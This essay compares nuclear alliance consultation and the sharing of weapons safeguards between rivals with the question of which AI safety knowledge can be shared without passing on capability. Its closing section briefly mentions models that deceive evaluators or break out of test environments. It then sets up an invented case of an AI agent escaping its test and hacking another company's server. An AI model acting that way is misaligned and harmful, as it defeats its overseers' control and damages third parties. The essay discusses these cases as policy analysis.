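The officials in charge have become less senior. In 2023 South Korea's principal deputy national security adviser convened the first meeting with two senior members of the US National Security Council. In June 2026 a deputy assistant secretary of war chaired for the United States. This may only mean the work has become routine.

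The June co-chairs agreed to report their results to the two defence ministers at the Security Consultative Meeting, the alliance's main annual defence talks. *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (Bahk, 2026) reported that the ministers had postponed the talks, which were first expected in October. The postponement came amid a dispute over wartime operational control, the authority to command the allies' combined forces in a war. Seoul wants to take over this authority from Washington before President Lee Jae Myung's term ends in 2030. American officials say South Korea has not yet met the agreed conditions.

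Washington was also reported that autumn to have restricted some intelligence about North Korea. South Korea's defence minister said the restrictions affected only a small part of military intelligence exchanges, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'* (2026). He and his American counterpart denied that the alliance was in trouble. The minister had good reason to play the matter down, but he did not deny that restrictions existed. The NCG still scheduled its next meeting, but the episode shows that the holder can share less without changing the agreement.

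### What South Koreans tell pollsters

Support for a South Korean bomb was high before the NCG existed and has remained high. In July 2026 the East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, asked 1,547 adults whether they supported possessing nuclear weapons "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists", and 69.1% said yes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, also in Seoul, asks whether South Korea should develop nuclear weapons, without mentioning the North. Its *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of the 1,000 people surveyed in February were in favour, the highest share since the institute began asking in 2010.

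| Year | East Asia Institute | Asan Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% | 70.2% (March) |
| 2023 | 58.5% (after the Declaration) | mid-60s (March, before the Declaration) |
| 2024 | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| 2025 | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| 2026 | 69.1% | 80.0% |

South Korean support for nuclear weapons fell by 11 points after the Washington Declaration and then recovered, according to the East Asia Institute. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the declaration reduced support for about a year. But Asan's figures had already dropped by March 2023, a month before the summit, so something else was lowering support.

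A third survey series supports the same conclusion. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a government-funded institute, interviewed about 1,000 people face to face between 15 April and 10 May 2023, before and after the summit. The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* (2023) reports that 60.2% favoured nuclear armament, down from 69% a year earlier. The institute attributed the fall to domestic politics and to South Koreans having begun to debate the idea seriously. The Declaration may still have reduced support a little further, but any effect was gone by 2024.

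The Korea JoongAng Daily linked the 2024 rebound to North Korea's growing ties with Russia. The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* (2024), as its title suggests, pointed to doubts about American guarantees. Both were happening at once, and a single yes-or-no question cannot separate their effects.

Many South Koreans would also rather have their own nuclear weapons than host American ones. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 71% favoured a national arsenal and 56% favoured bringing American nuclear weapons back. When respondents had to choose, 67% preferred a national arsenal and 9% an American deployment, The Japan Times (2022) reported. In Asan's 2026 poll, 60.4% supported the return of American weapons, but only 35.4% still did if their own city or province had to host them. A Korean version of nuclear sharing would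 therefore be a poor substitute for most of the people who want a national bomb.

Some South Koreans want nuclear latency, which means having the materials and skills to build a bomb quickly without building one. The Asan Institute for Policy Studies has listed this demand alongside those for a national bomb and the return of American weapons. A government could move some way towards latency while still attending NCG meetings.

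### The parties and their voters

In an August 2026 Gallup Korea telephone poll of 1,001 adults, 65% agreed that South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons. Agreement was 78% among supporters of the conservative People Power Party and 60% among those of the governing Democratic Party, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). It was 64% among people who identified with neither side, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament*. Fewer than one in ten of the people Gallup tried to interview took part, so the figures are less precise than the stated margin of error of 3.1 points implies.

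The politicians are further apart than their voters. Several conservatives have cited such polls in calling for a bomb, which the Korea Economic Institute called irresponsible and populist. But Yoon, a conservative president, reaffirmed the treaty in 2023. Lee's Democratic government has continued the NCG and confirmed with Washington that it wants to denuclearise the North. Although most of its supporters would go further, it has focused on wartime command and nuclear-powered submarines, neither of which would give South Korea a nuclear weapon.

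Gallup's poll may also help explain why support is so hard to change. Most respondents did not believe North Korea might start a war, but 58% of that group still wanted a bomb. Like the Germans of 1966, some may want it partly for status. Gallup interpreted the result to mean that many people see nuclear weapons as a deterrent rather than something to use.

### Why neither country built a bomb

Polls measure what people say they want, but governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons, and both governments held back. Consultation can't explain South Korea's restraint before 2023, though officials in Washington would like to credit it. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and stayed in it for 48 years before the NCG first met. At most, consultation helped persuade Yoon to drop the subject in 2023, which is plausible because the United States and South Korea paired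 their promises in the Declaration.

Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, used the East Asia Institute's 2023 survey to test whether trust in American protection makes South Koreans less keen on their country having nuclear weapons. It doesn't seem to, as many of the people who trusted the United States also wanted South Korea to have them. About 90% of respondents expected the United States to respond in some way to a North Korean nuclear attack, though only 34.4% expected it to use nuclear weapons, and 57.7% thought the Washington Declaration was an adequate response to the threat.

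Kim and Jeong think these South Koreans are worried about the future. Respondents who expected American power to decline relative to China's, or relations with North Korea to get worse, were more likely to favour a South Korean bomb. On this account, they behave a bit like a state that starts a war early because it expects to be weaker later. A better consultation procedure would do little for them, because they think the current arrangement works but doubt it will last. The study uses a single survey from one year, so it can show that the two views go together but not that one causes the other.

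Asan's newer figures fit this account. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of South Koreans who believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them rose from 48.9% to 59.1%. Support for a national bomb also rose, by almost four points, although it should have fallen if trust replaced the wish for a bomb.

American troops and pressure are a stronger explanation. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee started a nuclear weapons programme and gave it up after Washington pressed him. In a recent and milder example, South Korea launched its nuclear-powered submarine project in May 2026, after the Trump administration had approved the idea, according to The Korea Times' *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, US hold talks on OPCON transfer, alliance* (2026). A government that waits for American approval before it builds a nuclear engine is unlikely to build a warhead without that approval.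 Americans would probably not approve. In a 2026 survey of 1,207 American adults, 71% opposed a South Korean bomb, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed* (2026).

The public seems to value the troops too. When the unification institute made people choose in 2023, 49.5% preferred keeping American forces and 33.8% nuclear weapons. In Asan's 2026 poll, support for a bomb fell from 80% to 52.2% when pollsters mentioned that getting one might lead those forces to leave.

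But troops discourage an ally from seeking its own bomb only as long as it expects them to stay. *Breaking Bad*, a survey of South Korea's strategic elites, concludes that fears of a nuclear South Korea are exaggerated. It also found that 51% of those who opposed a bomb would come to support one if American protection failed, for example because the troops went home. These elites are closer to the decision than the average poll respondent, so their answers may matter more than the 80% poll figure. The Korea Economic Institute reports that President Trump has curtailed joint exercises and that his administration has floated a partial withdrawal.

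The treaty's own effect is harder to judge. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and a South Korean government could cite the North's arsenal. Much of the treaty's force therefore comes from how other countries would react. In West Germany's case, it also came from the number of promises the country had made. West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons well before it signed the treaty, and Germany repeated that renunciation in the 1990 agreement on reunification. With each promise, reversing the policy would have angered more countries.

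Support for building a bomb falls when people are asked about the consequences, although the size of the drop differs between polls. The unification institute asked its 2023 respondents about six possible harms, including sanctions, the end of the alliance and environmental damage, and support fell from about 60% to 36–37%. In Asan's 2026 poll, mentioning sanctions lowered support only from 80% to 63%. The polls asked different questions in different years, and the institute's survey also had people consider how likely each harm was, which may have made the harms seem more real. In both polls, a good deal of the headline support comes from people who aren't taking the consequences into account.

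I think these allies held back mostly because of American pressure and the drawbacks of going alone, which overlap because Washington could create many of those drawbacks itself. Consultation probably helps by giving leaders something to show voters when they decline to build a bomb.

A pollster could test this by assigning respondents at random to three groups, telling one that Seoul would get a larger part in nuclear planning, another that American troops would leave, and the third neither, then comparing their answers. Asan's poll asked about troops, sanctions and test sites, but not about a larger part in planning. For West Germany, cabinet and party papers from 1966 to 1969 could show whether ministers cited the NPG seat when arguing for signing the treaty.

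Future events may also help show which explanation is right. If the United States withdrew many of its troops while the NCG kept meeting, and Seoul then moved towards a bomb, that would show consultation had not been enough. If the NCG stopped meeting while the troops stayed, and Seoul did nothing, the group had probably not mattered much. We would learn little if Seoul suddenly lost both the troops and the NCG, because every explanation except the treaty and the other drawbacks of building its own bomb predicts the same result.

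### The French offer

Hughes had warned that German demands might revive if tension rose. Tension did rise when Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Trump's return to office added doubts about American protection. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection. President Emmanuel Macron replied in a televised address on 5 March that he would open a debate on using the French deterrent to protect European allies. He said the French president would still decide whether to use it.

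In May Macron said he was also willing to discuss stationing nuclear-armed French aircraft in other European countries. He set three conditions: France would not pay for anyone else's security, the deployment must not weaken France's own defence, and the French president would keep the final decision.

Macron went further in March 2026, in a speech at the submarine base of Île Longue. Under what he called forward deterrence, European partners could take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send its nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. Germany and Poland were among the countries that agreed to work with France on this. He again refused to share the decision to use the weapons.

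This is a large change for France, which has always stayed out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Germany would be making a familiar bargain with a second nuclear-armed state. It would learn more about French plans and practise alongside French forces, but would still have no power to order or stop a launch.

A German who doubts that an American president would risk New York for Berlin can also doubt that a French president would risk Paris. France's promise is more believable in one respect, because France is closer and would suffer more from a Russian victory in Europe, but its arsenal is far smaller than that of the United States. The argument that doubts about Washington are reviving demands for more is only partly right about Europe. Germany has asked more than one country for more protection and consultation, but it has not asked for its own nuclear weapons.

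South Koreans have no second nuclear-armed ally to approach, so those who lose faith in US protection are more likely to want their own nuclear weapons.

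## Can rivals make each other's weapons safer without making them stronger?

The United States shared ways of preventing nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia after the Cold War. It withheld them from China and Pakistan. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) tries to explain the difference.

An accidental nuclear explosion threatens more than the country that owns the weapon, because in a crisis another government might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. A state with good safeguards therefore seems to have good reason to share them, even with an enemy. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought any country that acquired a bomb should get this help, and he included Pakistan, China and Iran.

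Earlier studies mostly attributed a country's refusal to share safeguards to its motives. Helping a rival can be politically damaging. It can also look like approval of the rival's weapons, which might encourage other countries to build their own. Ding adds a practical obstacle: some safeguards are very hard to teach without revealing how one's own weapons work.

### What the lock does

Some safeguards prevent accidents. An environmental sensing device, for example, detects the difference between a warhead's normal flight and a fall off a loading truck, and keeps the warhead from arming if it falls. Other safeguards, such as permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on the American bombs in Europe, prevent unauthorised use. The people guarding a locked weapon don't have the code, which comes from higher up once the political leader has authorised the weapon's use. A thief or a mutinous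 officer who seized the warhead would have great difficulty setting it off.

A nuclear-armed state benefits from locks on a rival's weapons because they make it less likely that someone will start a war without orders. In 1962 an American president had to worry about both what the Soviet leader might order and what a Soviet officer might do without orders. Locks reduce the second risk. They don't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, and the Soviet leader could still order a launch, so the United States seemed to give up little by explaining how locks worked.

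### Why some methods are hard to hand over

Rivals can share a simple safeguard in a conversation or a paper. Once competent engineers hear that they can put a coded lock on a weapon and keep the code at headquarters, they can build their own version.

Later American locks are harder to share. Designers put them deep inside the warhead, so that anyone who tried to bypass one would probably ruin the weapon. Designing such a lock requires detailed knowledge of the rest of the warhead, so a foreign adviser would have to learn something about the recipient's design, and the advice would reveal something about the adviser's own.

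Written instructions also leave out much of what experienced engineers know, such as which parts tend to fail and which test results to distrust. Engineers mostly pass on this tacit knowledge by working closely with people, which makes it easy to reveal secrets by accident.

Ding argues that scientists can make a rival's weapons safer without making them stronger only if they have already built trust through technical cooperation. Scientists who have worked together for years on less sensitive subjects know roughly what the other side needs and can help without straying into weapon design. A complex safeguard should therefore reach a rival only where such cooperation already exists.

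### Four cases

Ding used interviews and archives to compare four cases. The column on contact is a rough summary of the history described below.

| Recipient | Years | Safeguards | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, then cut off | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
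| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

The United States helped the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons safety in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American precautions against unauthorised use in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He could do this without making an agreement with Moscow or letting Soviet engineers into American laboratories. The locks on the weapons were new and fairly crude, so a general description was useful. The United States could not check what Soviet engineers did with the information.

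The United States helped Russia through the weapons laboratories. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls first visiting the Russian weapons institutes in 1992, when he was director of Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Washington feared for the security of its weapons, materials and scientists. The laboratories worked together on basic science, which led to cooperation on more sensitive subjects. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Ding considers the exchanges up to 2007 a successful transfer of complex methods.

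China had asked for help well before the period Ding studied. In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited the Lop Nur nuclear test site, which no Westerner had seen before. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This argument was weak because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them. PALs are locks, and China had tested a bomb early enough to count as a nuclear-armed state under the treaty.

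Hecker and his colleagues concluded that in 1994 China still relied on careful handling instead of building safety into its warheads. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off accidentally at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. That October, Hecker's hosts at China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang showed particular interest in working on weapons safety and security. He recommended this to Washington as one of four subjects for cooperation, and suggested starting with basic science.

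The State Department had approved contact between the laboratories in July, but it limited the work to nonproliferation and to safeguards for nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the exchanges. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about espionage and about possible Chinese help for the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The two sides still held a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, showing technology for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. But the American scientists had lost the close ties they had built with China's weapon designers.

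In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the laboratories. Five years later China's weapons scientists were willing to resume if a senior American official first stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for the American stockpile, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the programme never restarted.

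Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume. American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive materials near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two governments later set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

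Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The money paid for training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but the administration decided not to share PALs. It cited legal restrictions, which carried more weight in Pakistan's case than in China's because the treaty counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear state. Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might hide a switch to disable their warheads.

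Helicopters and training could improve security without anyone looking inside a warhead. Locks could not, and neither government trusted the other enough for that.

### Politics, proliferation or technology?

Ding's best evidence against the political explanation is that the United States helped the Soviet Union but refused Pakistan the locks. If the political damage from helping had decided the matter, the Soviet Union should have been the least likely of the four to get help, because it was America's main enemy and had just put missiles in Cuba. Pakistan was an American partner against al-Qaeda from late 2001.

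Fear of proliferation fits more of the record. The Soviet Union and Russia already had large arsenals, so safety advice could hardly help them become nuclear powers, while Pakistan had only just become one. China fits less well, because the United States refused to give it safety advice even though it had had nuclear weapons since 1964.

But another version of the proliferation worry also fits China, because a state can have nuclear weapons and still have a lot to learn. By the time testing stopped, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China only 45 or 46. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. American officials may therefore have shared more with Russia because doing so was less risky, and the trust between the scientists may have mattered less than Ding thinks. Four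 cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as Russia had both the larger arsenal and the closer contact.

Hecker's account also gives politics a bigger role. He agrees that trust has to come first. But the Chinese scientists were keen and the Americans had a plan for building trust. By his account, Washington narrowed the programme and a political scandal ended it. Agnew seems to have been refused in the 1980s on a point of law, before anyone had worked out what a lock would reveal. Hecker is hardly neutral, since he helped to create the programme and ran the laboratory at the centre of the spying allegations. Still, the Americans' failure to agree on the word "beneficial" had nothing to do with how complicated a safeguard was.

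The two accounts are fairly compatible if politics limits how much contact scientists may have and the technology determines how much they need. One speech was enough for the early locks, and a government can allow a speech even when relations are very bad. The later methods needed years of visits, and a committee could stop any of them.

Contact also had a drawback. Hecker came to believe his Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons than in how American laboratories trained people, organised research and chose problems. In his view, knowledge of how to run a good laboratory can stay useful indefinitely, whereas information about a particular weapon soon goes out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons complex along lines similar to the American laboratories. If he is right, the laboratories passed on knowledge of military value even though they kept their visitors away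 from classified work, because this knowledge was also tacit and no classification rule covers it.

Hecker thinks the exchange was still worthwhile, partly because it gave the Americans their first good look at a very secretive programme. In 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage and found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, which had probably sped up its work. The panel nevertheless recommended a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, because they might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says Congress was not receptive to this.

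The United States refused to share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with China, but China may have got them anyway. In a 1994 paper arguing for American cooperation, Hecker and his colleagues guessed that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, though Hecker offers no proof. He does have evidence that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons and much less on security or safeguards.

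### Hints for France

France was an ally, but the United States had opposed its nuclear programme for about a decade. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) uses declassified documents to show that the United States began secretly helping France earlier than historians had realised. US policy changed after President Nixon met President Pompidou in February 1970. The Wilson Center's collection of the documents, *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, shows how the help grew.

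In March 1971 Nixon approved talks with France on nuclear safety and some help with its missiles. American experts could help France make its existing missiles more reliable, but not develop new ones. In the safety talks, the Americans could explain the principles of PALs but not the details, and could say nothing about weapon design. This is close to Ding's distinction between what people can pass on in conversation and what they can't. The safety talks caused less argument in Washington than the missile aid did, partly because American officials expected to learn about the French arsenal from them.

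By 1972 the French wanted help with the next generation of missiles and with smaller warheads. In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger for a French warhead. French scientists would describe what they were doing, and the Americans would tell them if they were going wrong. American law restricted the transfer of weapon design information, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought that criticism of someone else's design did not need Congress's consent. Galley agreed, and said that choosing between two ways of triggering a warhead did not need it either.

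But an adviser who rejects one of two designs has told the questioner which one to build. The French laboratory receives no drawings, yet it saves the time and money it would have spent on the wrong design. An expert could use the same method for safety, by telling a rival that a proposed lock would fail. To keep safety advice apart from design advice, a rule has to limit which questions the experts may answer, because a ban on handing over documents does little to separate the two.

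William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, saw that the new French requests would exceed the limits of earlier cooperation. Kissinger was thinking mostly about Europe. He hoped to use French ambitions to keep the European Community from uniting against the United States, and he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him very little for the time being.

It is unclear how much guidance France received. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described the new topics as "essentially dormant", and in 1975 another of Kissinger's aides told the French that the law was an obstacle. People interviewed by Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who first revealed the programme in 1989, told him that the cooperation was probably most intense later, under President Carter. They also doubted that anyone knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner. The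 Bush administration confirmed that the United States had shared some nuclear weapons information with France since 1972, but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais's *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned the method in his memoirs.

France had asked for missile assistance by the end of 1969, well before the safety talks began, so the talks can't have prompted that request. The two programmes ran side by side, and the French case shows how hard it is to enforce a line between safety and capability once experts are talking in private. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI from the history of PALs, and considers incident reporting and risk management safer subjects than technical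 help.

### Do safer weapons encourage risk?

Even a perfect lock that revealed no secrets might do harm. A government that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to keep them in a few well-guarded places, perhaps with the warheads stored apart from the missiles. This makes an attack slower to prepare and leaves time to reconsider. With reliable locks, the government can send weapons to the front, give them to more units and keep them ready to fire. Ding lists this risk among the standard reasons for withholding help.

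American history partly supports the objection. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as PALs, for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, and the United States kept weapons there for allied forces to deliver in a war. Without the locks, keeping the weapons so close to the front would probably have been harder to justify.

China's last nuclear tests show that safety and military usefulness can also improve together. Hecker's hosts told him in 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. During the week of his visit to Mianyang, China carried out a test at Lop Nur without telling him. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, this test was for a more advanced generation of warheads that later made it possible to put several on one missile. The test that demonstrated insensitive explosives came in July 1996. By the end of the series,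 China had smaller, lighter and safer designs.

Defenders of safety help can reply that the danger depends on what the recipient would do without it. The Soviet Union would have deployed its missiles with or without American locks, so better control of them was close to a pure gain. A frightened government may also deploy its weapons in a crisis even if they have no locks, and everyone would then prefer that they had them. The objection is stronger when the recipient is a new nuclear state that has not yet decided how to store and deploy its weapons.

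A holder can also choose safeguards that work best when the weapons stay in storage. Vaults, guards and accounting systems protect a stored warhead but do very little for one on a truck near the border. The United States gave Pakistan roughly this kind of help, although for other reasons.

Pakistan went on to develop the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for the battlefield, and first tested it in 2011. So withholding the American locks did not keep Pakistan from adopting a riskier posture. But Pakistan says it has its own code locks, and these may have made its generals more comfortable with battlefield nuclear weapons.

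## Which AI safety knowledge can be shared without passing on capability?

American weapons experts could explain how a coded lock works without explaining how a warhead works. AI developers find it harder to share safety knowledge without also sharing capability, because many of their safety methods change the model itself and can make it more useful as well as safer.

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues published a framework for deciding which kinds of safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together. For each of four research areas, they asked whether joint work would advance what the world's best AI systems can do, including harmful things, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give the partner an opportunity to do harm.

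Whether sharing gives a rival an advantage is a separate question, because a discovery that reaches both sides equally can advance the whole field without changing who is ahead. Sharing can also expose other secrets. For example, a team estimating the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack has to know where a country's networks are weak. A hostile partner could do harm by hiding a back door in jointly written software.

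### Why verification and protocols come out best

| Research area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
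| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This rarely improves the system, and the parties can agree beforehand on what they will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may still see how its owner guards it, and a partner who helps design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. Developing the tool in public and paying people to find flaws would make cheating harder.

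Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer does when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because they mostly contain what all sides already know. China and the United States already have some concerns in common. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, official Chinese guidance now names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, all of which worry American developers too.

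Infrastructure covers shared testing software and computers. Computers lent for safety research can also train a dangerous model, although other partners who use the same machines are more likely to notice. Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) carry more risk when they cover weapons or hacking, because the testers need expert knowledge that a state would rather keep. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations harder than in some other areas, but they don't advise against it.

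### What the ratings rest on

The ratings are based on argument rather than measurement. Bucknall and colleagues drew on published research, basic game theory and past cases of cooperation between rivals. They don't claim their list of risks is complete, and they left the benefits of each area for others to study. So the framework can show that a protocol is safe to share, but not whether sharing it would prevent accidents.

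Protocols score well partly because of how the framework defines them. If the partners write down only what everyone knows, nobody gives anything away, but the less advanced partner learns little. A protocol would help that partner more if it included something only the more advanced partner had learned, such as how to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. The "minimal" ratings would then be harder to defend.

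The case for verification has a different weakness. Two countries don't have to admit inspectors to study methods of checking each other's claims, but the inspections themselves expose secrets. The methods are also immature. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks was arguing against slowing down American AI, so he had a reason to be pessimistic. But Bucknall and colleagues also describe methods for verifying computer use as nascent, and methods for proving that a complex AI system meets a specification as severely underdeveloped. They would presumably see this as a reason to do the research.

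The framework also barely covers what a recipient might fear. Its 22 authors all gave Western affiliations, and they mostly discuss what a state might lose by cooperating. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise. A government with that suspicion may turn down even a harmless protocol. Pakistan had a similar suspicion that American locks would contain a hidden switch.

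### Why safety and capability overlap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards whatever answers people prefer. The same method can teach a model to politely refuse questions about nerve gas or to write better computer code, depending on which answers people favour, so a rival who learns to do the training well can use it for both.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured part of this overlap. They combined the results of 12 general tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests meant to measure safety. For MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, the rank correlation was 79%, where 100% would mean the same order on both. The general tests correlated with one another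 at only 67.5% on average. By this measure, MT-Bench, a common test of alignment (how well a model does what people want), largely measured capability.

The models are now old, and the correlation doesn't prove that alignment training raises capability, because larger models may do better at everything. But Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and they showed that there were often plausible verbal arguments for either conclusion. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2025 ratings, which rest on the same kind of argument.

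Some safety methods make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. An organization risks little by sharing such a method, but its rivals in a race have little reason to adopt it. The best methods to share would therefore improve safety while leaving capability roughly unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) may describe one such method. Adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

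Better control can also be dangerous in itself. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army that can't rely on an AI system will probably keep it away from important decisions, but may become less careful once the system seems controllable. American officials raised the same objection to giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

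Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point to censorship, a use that the framework does not list. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A better way to train refusals would work on these prompts as well as on questions about bombs. A holder that cares about this has to ask a fifth question, about what the recipient will make its models refuse, in addition to the framework's four.

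*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) extends the worry to catastrophes, because a technique that makes a model do exactly what its operator wants also makes it a better tool for an operator who wants to kill people. It therefore proposes looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control over a model's behaviour. Such methods, if found, would be good candidates for sharing with a rival.

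Sharing dangerous-capability tests can also pass on capability because someone who wanted a model that could help make a weapon could use the test scores to guide its training. Developers improve a model by trying many versions and keeping those that score better. For most kinds of weapons work, a good way to score a model is hard to find because nobody can safely check whether its advice works. A detailed test written by specialists provides one by dividing the task into steps, with marks that show which steps the model still gets wrong.

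### Six items from one accident

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act by itself. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the software around its test environment, escapes and breaks into another company's server. The developer repairs the flaw and trains the agent to stay inside the test environment. The developer now has six things that others might want. The sorting below illustrates how the framework's questions apply to this invented case, and a different accident could change several of the answers.

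| Item | Rival state | Allied government | Competing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Summary, after the repair | Full report | Full report, after the repair |
| Blank reporting template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test protocol | Without performance tips | Yes | Without performance tips |
| Full test questions and solutions | No | Its testing institute only | No |
| Safeguard's training method | Only if it adds little capability | Yes | Usually |
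| Model weights | No | No | No |

The incident report describes what the agent did, how it escaped and what damage followed. It wouldn't help anyone much to build a stronger model, though it would show them that a model can now do this. The bigger risk is that attackers could use the flaw it describes until every affected company has fixed it, and that it may reveal how the victim protects its network. An ally's government may need those details at once to protect its own networks. A rival needs to know that agents of this kind can escape and roughly how, and a summary can cover that later.

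Incident reports seem worth sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks sharing information about incidents second among its priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It counts attacks, near misses and lessons from responding to attacks as incident information, and finds that organisations now mostly learn these things in isolation.

A blank incident-report template can be shared with anyone because it lists the facts a report should contain, such as the date, type of system and severity, but no facts about a particular system. A state could still press for a definition of "incident" that leaves out its own failures, and Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies have skewed international technical standards in their own favor before.

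The test protocol specifies how long the agent runs, which tools it has, how many attempts it makes and what counts as an escape, so that others can repeat the experiment. Most of this is ordinary good practice. But a thorough protocol also contains tips for getting the best performance out of a model, such as telling it to "think step by step". The developer could remove those tips before giving the protocol to a competitor, but the competitor would then be running a weaker test than the developer's own.

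The full questions and solutions are much more sensitive. For an escape test, they would be a set of locked environments with instructions for breaking out of each. A rival could train an agent on them. Even a recipient with good intentions could spoil the test, because a model that has seen the answers in training scores well without having the skill. An ally should therefore keep them inside its testing institute and away from its own AI companies. Questions about bias or false statements are much less likely to teach anyone something dangerous, but they too lose their value as a test once developers can train on them.

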